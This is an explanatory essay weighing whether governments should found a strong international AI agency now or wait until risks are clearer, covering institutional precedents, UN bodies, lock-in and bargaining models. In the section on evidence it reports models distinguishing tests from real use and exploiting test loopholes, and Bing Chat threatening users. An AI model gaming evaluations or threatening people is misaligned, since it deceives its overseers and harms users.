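# Whether to Design an International AI Agency Before Its Risks Are Understood

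## What a strong international AI agency would be, and where negotiations stand

An international AI agency is a proposed body through which governments would jointly oversee the most capable artificial intelligence systems. No worldwide body with binding powers over AI exists. Proposals for an agency usually borrow from older organisations, and the two most popular models are very different. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses research but does not tell governments what to do. A politician who calls for "an agency for AI" may mean either kind of body.

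In this debate, a strong agency is an international body that can set binding rules for states or developers, inspect them, license their work or order a halt. The harder dispute is about when to create one. Some people want governments to do it now because AI develops faster than treaties do. Others expect that an agency designed today would target the wrong dangers and be hard to correct.

### Weak and strong functions

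In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho and colleagues (2023) list eight functions that an international body might perform. Four concern science and technology: supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) and spreading access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety norms and standards, helping countries implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as computing power, data and models. Ho and colleagues then combine these functions into four model institutions.

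| Model | What it would do | Precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Assess the science and build expert consensus | IPCC; the scientific panel on ozone depletion |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states to apply them, possibly monitor compliance | IAEA; International Civil Aviation Organization; Financial Action Task Force |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop advanced systems and spread access to them | Gavi, the vaccine alliance; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank |
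| AI Safety Project | Give leading researchers computing power and model access for safety research | The physics laboratory CERN; the fusion project ITER |

Only the Advanced AI Governance Organization could become a strong agency, though it would not have to be one. Its three precedents differ widely in legal force. The IAEA's inspectors have treaty rights of access. The Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering, has no treaty behind its recommendations and relies on peer review and public lists of countries that fall short. The strength of a standard-setting agency therefore depends on whether states are free to ignore its standards.

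An international body's functions are weak if every state and developer is free to disregard the results. Weak functions include assessing science, convening governments, and collecting incident reports and passing them on. "Weak" refers only to legal power, so a weak body can still be useful. Climate negotiators, for example, rely heavily on assessments by the IPCC, which is weak in this sense.

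Strong functions take that freedom away, and they depend on one another. A binding standard might require every developer to run a given set of tests before releasing a model. To check whether developers comply, the agency needs a right of inspection, so that it can enter data centres, examine records or test models without an invitation. Licensing requires a developer to get permission before training or release begins. An order to halt stops a training run or service already under way. Ho and colleagues count audits and licences as ways of monitoring compliance, but orders to halt are not among their eight functions. The closest is control of inputs, because an agency that controlled the supply of chips could withhold them from a project. Some later proposals go further, including a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, that would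 forbid the largest training runs.

The Institute for Law and AI's review *International AI Institutions* is broader, grouping forty-nine proposals for new bodies under seven models. Four of the models are weak: scientific consensus-building, political consensus-building, joint research, and the distribution of benefits or access. Enforcement of standards or restrictions is strong by definition. Coordination of regulation could be weak or strong, depending on whether members have to obey, and so could stabilisation and emergency response.

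The review also gives reasons for caution about new institutions of any kind. It notes that proposals that draw analogies with organisations from decades ago often underestimate how much global governance has changed since. States now tend to extend existing norms and bodies to new problems, and US policy has moved from treaties towards non-binding agreements. One question the review leaves to later research is what rules should govern changes to an agency's mission as AI develops. Much of the disagreement over timing depends on the answer, because a bad start matters less if an agency can easily change its mission.

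### Targets, deep uncertainty and the Collingridge dilemma

An agency with strong powers needs a defined target for its rules. The target may be a kind of risk, a level or measure of capability, or a set of actors, and most working regimes combine these. For the IAEA, the risk is a nuclear bomb, the measure is a quantity of nuclear material, and the actors are mainly states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons.

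For AI, each of these is in dispute. The risks that Ho and colleagues described in 2023 included chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation, and accidents with systems that fail to act as intended in new circumstances. The agency's design would depend on which of these risks it prioritized. An agency focused mainly on misuse by criminals would monitor who gets access to finished models, while one focused on systems slipping out of their developers' control would have to inspect laboratories before models are released, which would require different staff and legal rights.

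Regulators cannot measure a model's capability directly, so they often use a compute threshold as a proxy. This is a rule that applies to any model whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). The operations are easy to count, but the threshold is useful only to the extent that computing power predicts danger.

An agency might bind only the few companies at the frontier, the states that host them, or everybody. Which of these it should bind depends partly on the cost of training. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a project that only the richest firms could afford in one year would cost a hundredth as much four years later, and rules written for a handful of companies would not cover most of those able to carry it out.

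Mis-targeting happens when an agency aims its powers at a risk, capability or actor that turns out not to be the one that matters. Ho and colleagues warned that rapid progress would make it hard for their own proposed agency, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, to set standards that keep up with the risks and have the right scope. They did not conclude from this that governments should do without such an agency.

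The aim is hard to choose because of deep uncertainty, meaning that people cannot agree on the possible outcomes, their probabilities or the right model of the problem. With advanced AI, informed people disagree about which disasters are even possible, and more data of the present kind may not settle the matter, since they also disagree about what the data would mean. A fire insurer, by contrast, may not know which house will burn, but she knows what a fire is, has records of how often fires happen, and roughly agrees with her competitors about what causes them.

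Even a weak agency, such as a scientific panel, has this problem. The Institute for Law and AI's review cites an objection from a scholar named Roberts that almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments preceded the IPCC. AI has had no such preparation, and there is much less agreement on some of its risks. The review suggests that without decisive evidence, a panel might produce open dispute among researchers instead of the consensus governments had hoped for. Still, a panel's failure to agree would bind nobody, unlike the wrong rules from a licensing body.

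Waiting for the uncertainty to clear risks letting a technology become hard to control. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society could steer it easily but does not know its effects well enough to choose a direction. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is part of the economy and people's habits, and changing its course is slow and expensive. Collingridge was writing about technologies, but something similar may be true of the institutions that govern them. Founders can write almost anything into an agency's first text, but they do so when they know least, and their choices tend to persist after the reasons for them have gone, which is known as lock-in. A government that hurries to create an agency therefore risks making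 mistakes that are hard to undo.

### What exists in December 2026

The United Nations has two AI bodies, both weak by design. They grew out of the Global Digital Compact, which all 193 member states adopted in 2024, and the UN General Assembly set their mandates in an August 2025 resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. Each year the panel issues a summary of existing research, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of at most two days, which alternates between Geneva and New York and ends in a summary by its co-chairs. Neither body can make rules. The resolution also confines both to non-military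 AI, so governments have already made one choice about what the bodies should target.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that it drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. The Scientific Panel presented a preliminary report there. According to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026), the report's evidence concerned human rights violations, harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions. Hickok and colleagues write for an advocacy group with a strong interest in human rights, which may have influenced what they chose to mention. Even so, an agency built around those harms would look quite different from one built to keep powerful systems under control.

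Under its own resolution, the UN General Assembly may decide whether to continue both bodies' mandates when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027 and runs into 2028. The resolution sets no date on which the bodies would end unless states renewed them. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped to secure the creation of both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that the review is the only point at which they could "potentially" get "more teeth". He added that member states may bring new resolutions to the Assembly whenever they like, so timing is less of an obstacle than politics.

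Agreement at the UN has become harder to reach. The General Assembly adopted the founding resolution without a vote in August 2025, but on 25 November 2026 one of its committees approved a Russian draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft would affirm the UN's role in discussing non-military AI and development. The United States objected that it favoured particular technologies, and the European Union complained that it tried to influence the coming digital review before the substantive talks had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its own objections mainly procedural. Given these objections, the 57 votes were not necessarily a rejection of any UN role. Still, the draft failed to win consensus even though it contained no binding powers, two days after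 the Secretary-General had asked for something more ambitious.

That request came at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados held on 23 November 2026. António Guterres called on member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk management "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight" (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). At the close of the summit, he asked states only to "begin discussions" on a framework (UN News, via allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, 2026). The proposal includes shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that lack the means to put these into practice.

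This was a call, and as of early December 2026 states have adopted no framework. The organisers did not expect the summit to produce one. Three days beforehand, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said of the proposal, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", and described it as something countries could use to build their own national safety arrangements, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The programme excluded military uses and provided for no negotiated outcome. The text the summit issued, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). As Gill describes it, the framework would be weak even if states agreed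 to all of it. "Independent oversight" could become inspection, but only if states later made it binding.

Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will handle the follow-up. Member states had not yet chosen that successor when the summit met. An AFP report in The Express Tribune describes international regulation as "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. American technology executives had agreed to a code of conduct in Washington in September, but it was voluntary.

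There is nonetheless some support for going further. Gill counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, compared with three in 2017. Norway and Finland have issued a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which 32 states and the European Commission had signed by late November, according to Global Issues. Unlike the UN mandates, the call at least specifies a target, since its title refers to frontier models, the most capable ones.

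China has promoted its own organisation. On 16 July 2026, twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). By November it had 38 founding members, of which China was the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Unlike either UN body, it will be a full intergovernmental organisation with a headquarters. The RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists the new organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. These functions are also weak, so the organisation does not provide what advocates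 of a strong agency say is missing, though it may compete with the UN for the same governments' attention.

### Three positions on what to do next

People who favor waiting want governments to keep to weak functions until they understand the dangers better, because a strong agency based on guesses would probably aim at the wrong targets and be hard to redirect. Others want to found a strong agency now. They argue that creating one takes so long that governments must start before anyone has demonstrated the danger, and correct the agency's faults as they go. A third group would build the agency in steps, starting with modest duties and agreeing in advance on triggers, which are conditions that would start a stronger duty or a new negotiation.

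## The case that an agency designed now would aim at the wrong things

The case for waiting is about timing. Its supporters rarely argue that AI is harmless or that treaties never work. The strongest version of their argument, given below, combines points from different writers.

1. Nobody yet knows which risk, capability or set of actors a strong agency ought to target.
2. The text that founds a strong agency has to name a target all the same.
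3. An agency's founding choices tend to persist after the reasons for them have gone.
4. An agency with the wrong target makes it harder to create one with the right target.

Conclusion: a strong agency founded now will probably guard against the wrong thing and obstruct a better one.

"Probably" is a strong claim because three things have to go wrong in a row. The founders have to choose the wrong target, their successors have to leave it uncorrected, and the agency then has to block a better one. If each step had a 50% chance once the previous one had happened, the whole sequence would have a one-in-eight chance. Each step would need a chance of about 80% for the sequence to be more likely than not. A government might still decide that a one-in-eight risk of a serious and lasting mistake justifies waiting, but it would have to compare that risk with the risk of having no agency.

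### Disagreement about the target

Governments agree more about nuclear weapons than about AI. In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, an essay in the Yale Journal of International Affairs, Nabil points out that China, Russia and the United States would all tend to call nuclear proliferation harmful. They don't share a view of AI's long-term dangers, and they disagree even on narrow questions. In a 2023 UN vote on a non-binding resolution about autonomous weapons, five countries, including India and Russia, voted against, and eight, including China, abstained.

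In *Global AI governance*, Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) describe a split between scholars most worried about threats to human existence and those most worried about harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions. They saw the same split between the United Kingdom, which stressed long-term safety, and the European Union, which stressed existing harms.

The dispute continues. In *Governing AI Beyond the Hype*, Enriquez (2026) wants global governance to address AI's social and economic harms. Guterres warned the Security Council on 24 November 2026 about AI-assisted targeting in war, AI in the command of nuclear weapons, and the spread of falsehoods, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

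A wrong choice would use up political attention as well as money. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) warned leaders considering an international agency that predictions of superintelligence (AI that surpasses people at virtually everything) rested on uncertain assumptions. His example of misdirected policy was the voluntary commitments the White House had just negotiated with AI companies. These covered only models more powerful than any then available, so they did little to address the products the companies were already selling.

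O'Shaughnessy also doubted that more data and computing power would keep producing better systems, but they have. An agency designed around his expectations in 2023 would have been badly prepared for the AI of 2026. His mistake somewhat supports the general argument that people choose targets badly when they know little, though it weakens his own advice about which problems to put first.

Not everyone accepts that the target is unknown. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) says the main gap in global governance is the lack of red lines, particularly for AI that people could not control or contain. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), accepts the uncertainty but treats it as a reason for governments to set conservative limits on development, since nobody can reliably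 predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities. Governments can limit the size of training runs without knowing which capability will turn out to be dangerous, but this works only if computing power remains a fair guide to danger.

Waiting also helps only if the uncertainty shrinks. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, are among the best-known opponents of drastic controls on AI, which they expect to spread through society gradually, as electricity did. Yet in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that the deepest disagreements will persist, because the two camps differ in worldview and in what they count as evidence. They call expert consensus on AI risk unlikely, which is a problem for any plan to found an agency once the experts agree.

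Narayanan and Kapoor answer that research can still settle particular questions. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. They think catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend with disastrous results, is similar in that the true risk may be zero and research could help show whether it is. If they are right, an agency designed later could draw on better knowledge of the risk. But developers keep replacing their models, whereas an asteroid stays on much the same course while astronomers study it, so a reassuring result about one generation of models may not hold for the next.

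### What a founding text has to specify

A state that admits foreign inspectors will want to know what they may look for and what happens if they find it. A company that needs a licence has to know which models the requirement covers. Drafters who give an agency strong powers must therefore define what those powers cover, and the definitions can become outdated. Narayanan and Kapoor give examples from domestic regulation. A law that labels all AI in hiring or insurance "high-risk" treats software that reads scanned forms the same as software that decides who gets the job. A law that distinguishes only between fully automated decisions and all others discourages firms from trying new forms of human oversight that fall in between. They see these problems as a reason to draft rules flexibly, not as an argument against regulation. A treaty would face the same problems, and many governments would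 have to agree to correct it.

Drafters would have to define more than the popular comparison with the IAEA suggests. AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (September 2026) reported another call for the nuclear model. Roberts and colleagues object that people disagree about where the field of AI begins and ends and about what counts as harm, and that an agency covering all of AI would need unprecedented powers, including access to private companies' work. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan add that nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium. They see no such physical bottleneck in AI, where the main techniques are public and rivals can match the best models within months.

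Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, shares some of these doubts. In July 2026 he told a Russian news agency that he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance, according to RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026). He asked how anyone could lump together developments in Russia, China and the United States and pretend to manage them. Grossi preferred a practical approach with some common criteria, in which officials would work with leading companies to secure minimum guarantees.

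However, computing power may be a bottleneck. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) observed that a few suppliers provide most of the world's computing power, and suggested that a central body might govern large computing resources rather than AI in general. How well this would work depends on how much it costs to train dangerous models, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect that cost to keep falling.

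The best reply to the second premise is that a broad mandate need not name one target. Cihon and colleagues note that "energy" and "the environment" have no sharp boundaries either, and governments run ministries for both. This shows that a loosely defined subject is manageable, but a government can redirect its ministries at any time. An international agency has only the powers that states have agreed to give it, and states are unlikely to accept inspections whose purposes will be decided later. Nabil objects to this kind of agency, one with a wide remit and no specific mandate, which he expects would struggle to reconcile its members' rival priorities.

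Cihon and colleagues describe a related trade-off between how many states join an agreement and how much it demands of them. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change expected the US Senate to reject a strict treaty, so they settled for national pledges with few legal obligations, which a president could accept without the Senate's approval. A vague mandate might similarly attract members to an AI agency but leave it weak.

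Still, the premise is too strong, because a founding text could set up the agency, its staff and its voting rules and leave the exact targets to later decisions by its members. Whether this keeps the agency from aiming at the wrong things depends on how easily members can make and revise those decisions.

### How an early mistake would last

Cihon, Maas and Kemp wrote before the current wave of proposals, when Canada and France were seeking support for an international panel on AI. They compared what had happened in trade, climate, labour and other fields to judge whether one central organisation would serve AI better than many overlapping ones. They thought a central body could save money, help poorer states take part, and have more influence over governments, but warned that it would be slow to create and brittle afterwards.

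As evidence that international agreements take a long time, Cihon and colleagues cite the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%, while the trade round that began in 1986 took 125 parties 91 months to agree to a 38% cut. AI looks harder than average to negotiate, they argue, because a few states have much more at stake than the rest and companies know more than governments do. Slow negotiation makes an agency more likely to aim at the wrong things, since the technology will change between the first draft and the first inspection. Advocates of founding an agency now can cite the same figures as a reason to start early.

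They use "brittleness" to mean that the features that make an institution stable may also stop it adapting to problems outside its original mission. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), which is about technology more generally, traces lock-in to causes such as coordination effects, sunk costs and organisational routines. A mistake in an international agency could persist in several ways.

The most obvious obstacle to correcting an agency's aims later is the difficulty of amending its treaty. Changing a treaty usually requires the consent of many of the states that made it, and by default an amendment binds only those that accept it. The UN Charter is particularly hard to amend, because two thirds of the members must ratify any change, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. States with leading AI companies would probably demand a veto or something close to it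 before joining a strong agency. They would also have the most reason to keep a rule that had stopped restraining their companies. Cihon and colleagues cite the International Labour Organization, which had great difficulty reforming its membership rules and rule-making in the 1990s.

An agency also gives some people an interest in keeping its current mandate. Suppose it hires several hundred engineers to audit the largest training runs, and the main danger later comes from small models that anyone can run. The engineers' jobs and the director's budget would still depend on auditing large runs. Companies that have paid to comply may also defend the old rules, because newcomers would have to bear the same costs. Cihon and colleagues warn that a central agency gives lobbyists a single place to apply pressure, and point to undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the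 2009 flu pandemic. Roberts and colleagues think an "IAEA for AI" would be more vulnerable to capture than the original, because technology companies have strong commercial reasons to shape its rules.

A body that already exists can crowd out rivals. Finance ministries that pay for one AI agency will be reluctant to pay for another, and diplomats can tell reformers to take their ideas to the very agency the reformers want to replace. Cihon and colleagues argue that a central body that is ineffective but survives may become a "blockade", while one that fails publicly could discredit better proposals. Their best example of crowding out is a successful body, the World Trade Organization, which is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules.

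Even a well-run agency can do harm outside its chosen target. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protected the ozone layer partly by encouraging manufacturers to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, potent greenhouse gases that turned out to be a climate problem. Governments took nearly three decades to agree on an amendment to phase them down. Cihon and colleagues cite this as evidence against fragmented governance, because no central authority made the ozone and climate regimes fit together. It also supports the argument that an agency could aim at the wrong things, since the protocol worked well for ozone while making climate change worse.

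Finally, an agency may falsely reassure voters and ministers that somebody is dealing with AI, so they turn to other problems. Cihon and colleagues note that states sometimes move an issue to a forum without power to placate the public. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly fear that governments relying on nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, may neglect the defences that would matter once a model leaks. This concern is plausible but rests more on reasoning than on cases, and an agency could instead increase attention to AI if its reports kept the subject in the news.

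The main reply to these arguments is that persistence depends on design. Cihon and colleagues themselves say that central bodies need not be brittle, and that periodic renegotiation, modular expansion, rules based on broad principles, and sunset clauses can all help. They say that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, and that a poor one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". Scattered institutions are also open to capture, since rich companies and states can afford to send people to every meeting while smaller groups cannot. Their paper therefore supports careful design more clearly than delay. It supports delay only if hurried founders would design the agency badly.

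### What the sceptics would do in the meantime

Most of these writers still propose some action. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to make reducing uncertainty a goal in its own right. Under their proposals, governments would fund research on how criminals use AI, about which little is known, and require more monitoring of AI's uses and failures. Governments would also tell researchers what kinds of evidence they need, and judge every AI policy partly by whether it helps people learn about the risks.

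Kapoor and Narayanan would also invest in resilience, the capacity to limit damage when something goes wrong. Many of the measures would be useful however AI develops, including early-warning systems, mandatory reporting of accidents, protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. In their 2026 essay, they point to the response to early internet worms. Companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and distributed fixes faster, and governments did not restrict access to computers. To protect against biological attacks, they suggest better screening of synthetic biology orders and tighter tracking of dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

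People who disagree about the distant future can support much of this. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor et al. (2025) report substantial agreement on near-term policy with people who take the prospect of much more powerful AI seriously.

A more controversial part of the programme is Narayanan and Kapoor's support for several regulators instead of one and for competition among developers, including through open models that anyone can download. They acknowledge that these measures could make a superintelligent system harder to control, so they advise caution and a readiness to change course. But nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already copied, so their alternative to a locked-in agency also includes a step that governments could not reverse.

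Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, which needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. They describe the US response so far as underwhelming. That reluctance weakens the case for waiting, because delay is useful only if someone uses it to learn and prepare.

Roberts and colleagues would strengthen the existing "regime complex", the loose network of overlapping institutions that work on AI. These include UN agencies, the G7, standards bodies and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Roberts and colleagues want these bodies to share information, agree on who does what and settle conflicts. The OECD could provide expert guidance for now, preferably at the request of the more representative G20. They take encouragement from climate policy, which came to rely more on cities, companies and national governments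 after the 2009 Copenhagen conference failed to produce a meaningful global agreement.

The record of existing AI bodies is less encouraging, as Roberts and colleagues acknowledge. UNESCO's 193 members adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but fewer than a quarter had since worked with UNESCO to implement it. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also predicts many institutions rather than one. It argues that such an arrangement could adapt to new technology, but warns that it could leave gaps and let dissatisfied states turn to whichever body suits them.

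Nabil would have the UN set up working groups and then address arms control, human rights and development separately, through the agencies that already handle them. He recommends starting with voluntary frameworks and non-military uses, which is close to what the UN has since done. He accepts that some problems may eventually require new institutions.

Cihon and colleagues suggest monitoring whether the existing bodies' rules contradict one another, whether the bodies cooperate, and whether they act to fill gaps without a central authority telling them to. Persistent failure would strengthen the case for a central agency. They leave the question of how much failure is enough to political debate, so a government that preferred never to act could always ask for another review.

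In the meantime, AI companies make many of the choices that an agency would otherwise make. They decide which dangers to test for and when a model is safe to release, within whatever limits national law sets. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026), a paper on AI policy in Africa, argues that governments that postpone dealing with longer-term risks may be narrowing their future options, because today's decisions about infrastructure and standards will shape AI for years. Guterres told the Security Council that power on this scale "cannot go unaccountable", and that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account.

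Leaving the field to companies is also a design choice, and it too can make early decisions hard to reverse. That does not make a strong agency the better choice, since governments can also pass national laws or expand the duties of existing bodies. But Roberts and colleagues themselves point out that companies have the least to gain from strict protections. A company can correct a badly chosen safety test in a week, whereas a treaty body might need years, but the company can drop a good test just as quickly.

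## The case that waiting for demonstrated danger leaves too little time

People who want an agency now and people who want to wait describe the problem similarly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "evidence dilemma". Developers improve AI quickly, while researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about its effects. A government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work or even do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. The report recommends no policy, and both sides can cite it.

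Advocates of acting now think waiting is the worse mistake, for four independent reasons. Founding an agency takes a long time, during which AI keeps advancing quickly. The first clear proof of danger may be the disaster itself. States lose bargaining power once one of them, or one company, is far ahead. People who prefer inaction can keep demanding proof indefinitely.

### Slow founding and fast technology

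The argument about speed compares the time it takes to found an agency with the warning time governments would have. Founding time runs from the start of serious talks until the agency can do its work. Warning time runs from when governments accept that a danger is real until they can no longer prevent it. If founding takes five years and the warning time is two, governments have to begin three years before they accept that the danger is real. Nobody knows how long either period would be for AI, but major treaties have usually taken years.

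Bengio and colleagues observe that the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, so the technology can change while legislators are still drafting laws. For example, some governments tied legal duties to the computing power developers use to train a model. Developers then made large gains by letting trained models compute for longer before answering, and thresholds based on training do not measure that additional computing.

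Delay may also make an agency's job harder. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls to a third each year. The draft would monitor every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If that rate continued, inspectors would have to lower the limit to about five chips after one year and less than one after three to keep the same assurance.

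Rapid AI progress also weakens the case for setting rules early. AI development has already made the early compute thresholds partly outdated, and the same would soon happen to an agency's fixed list of forbidden models. The argument therefore supports starting slow work now, such as hiring engineers, negotiating rights of entry and testing inspection equipment, more strongly than it supports deciding what to restrict. It also assumes that frightened governments would negotiate about as slowly as calm ones, which may be false.

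### When the first proof is the disaster

Waiting for a warning works only if one comes. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that the space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before breaking apart on its tenth launch in 1986. The successes reassured its engineers, but nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle that failed on one launch in four would still get through nine launches about 7.5% of the time.

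However, the example also supports the other side. Casper and colleagues say the engineers neglected safety warnings, so somebody had noticed the danger. The engineers needed to take weak evidence more seriously, which is a smaller demand than acting without evidence.

Even weak evidence of danger may be hard to get with AI. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Those developers took precautions without proof of danger, which is roughly what advocates of an early agency want governments to do.

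The MIRI draft adds a reason to act before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once a system exists that could cause a catastrophe in ordinary use, an agency has to control how people run it as well as how they train its successors, which would require much more intrusive inspection.

Governments that act without proof may be responding to a false alarm. Suppose they create an agency to prevent a catastrophe, and ten years pass without one. Supporters will credit the agency, critics will say the danger never existed, and the absence of a catastrophe will be consistent with both explanations. If the public sides with the critics, finance ministers can cut the agency's budget, and fewer people will believe the next warning, which may be true.

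How much credibility the founders would lose after a false alarm probably depends on what they had claimed. Officials who said only that they could not rule out a disaster, and who named the test results that would reassure them, could later stand down without much embarrassment. States would take a bigger risk under the MIRI draft, whose preamble has them declare themselves alarmed that superintelligence "would lead to the deaths of all people". If somebody then built a superintelligent system and nothing terrible happened, the signatories would struggle to persuade anyone of a different danger.

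### Bargaining before anyone has won

Rivals may find it easier to agree while each still fears losing the race to superintelligence, because the winner will have no reason to share the benefits. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a possible bargain between the United States and China, in which each promises that if it develops superintelligence first, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A country with a 20% chance of winning would rather have a guaranteed fifth of the resulting power than a 20% chance of all of it, because the two are equal on average but the gamble leaves it with nothing four times out of five.

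The same reasoning applies within a country. Nearly all Americans might agree today that no small group should be able to seize complete control of their government. As it becomes clearer who stands to gain such power from AI, those people will do more to keep it.

Bargaining power may fade gradually, though. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) finds that a state with an 80% chance of winning may still gain from a treaty, and that the weaker side can offer concessions if the leader hesitates. The leader's choice depends largely on how dangerous it thinks the race is. In an example with invented numbers, an equal share of a safe future is worth 1, victory 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe 0. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning and sees no risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 1.2, so it stays out of the treaty. If it sees a 30% risk that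 the race ends in catastrophe, racing is worth only 0.84, and signing is better. The break-even risk is about 17%. Evidence of danger could therefore make a treaty more likely even as the gap between the rivals grows, which is a point in favour of waiting.

A close race also makes an agreement harder to police. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Either could secretly resume development, so each needs enough time to notice and respond to the other's cheating. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch the halted leader. But both countries keep adding chips, and after two years the follower would need only 5.74 months. The shorter this period, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. In the model, the period falls below 6.89 months after 18.9 months of the pause, and adequate monitoring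 then costs more than the countries gain from cooperating.

Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan presents the numbers as an illustration, so the direction of each effect matters more than its exact size. Evenly matched rivals may be more willing to sign an agreement but less able to trust it.

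Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead over China at about seven months. On that estimate, the lead is small enough that both countries still have something to bargain for. The argument's bigger weakness is that a country that had won the race could ignore a promise it made when it was unsure of winning. An early bargain would help only if it included something the winner could not easily undo, such as foreign inspectors already at work in its data centres or shared control over its chips.

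### Who decides when there is enough evidence

Casper and colleagues object to governments demanding strong evidence before requiring anyone to produce it. One of their examples is California Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 and said that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science".

Casper and colleagues argue that the existing evidence is lopsided. Companies choose what to disclose. After Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft patched the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers can easily count a model's openly offensive statements, but its subtler effects on society are hard to study in a laboratory. Technology companies have also funded or employed a large majority of academic computer scientists at some point.

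An industry can cite gaps in the evidence as a reason to wait. Casper and colleagues call this the "Deny and Delay Playbook" and find it in debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. S. J. Green, a research director who helped British American Tobacco play down the risks of smoking, later broke with the company. He wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

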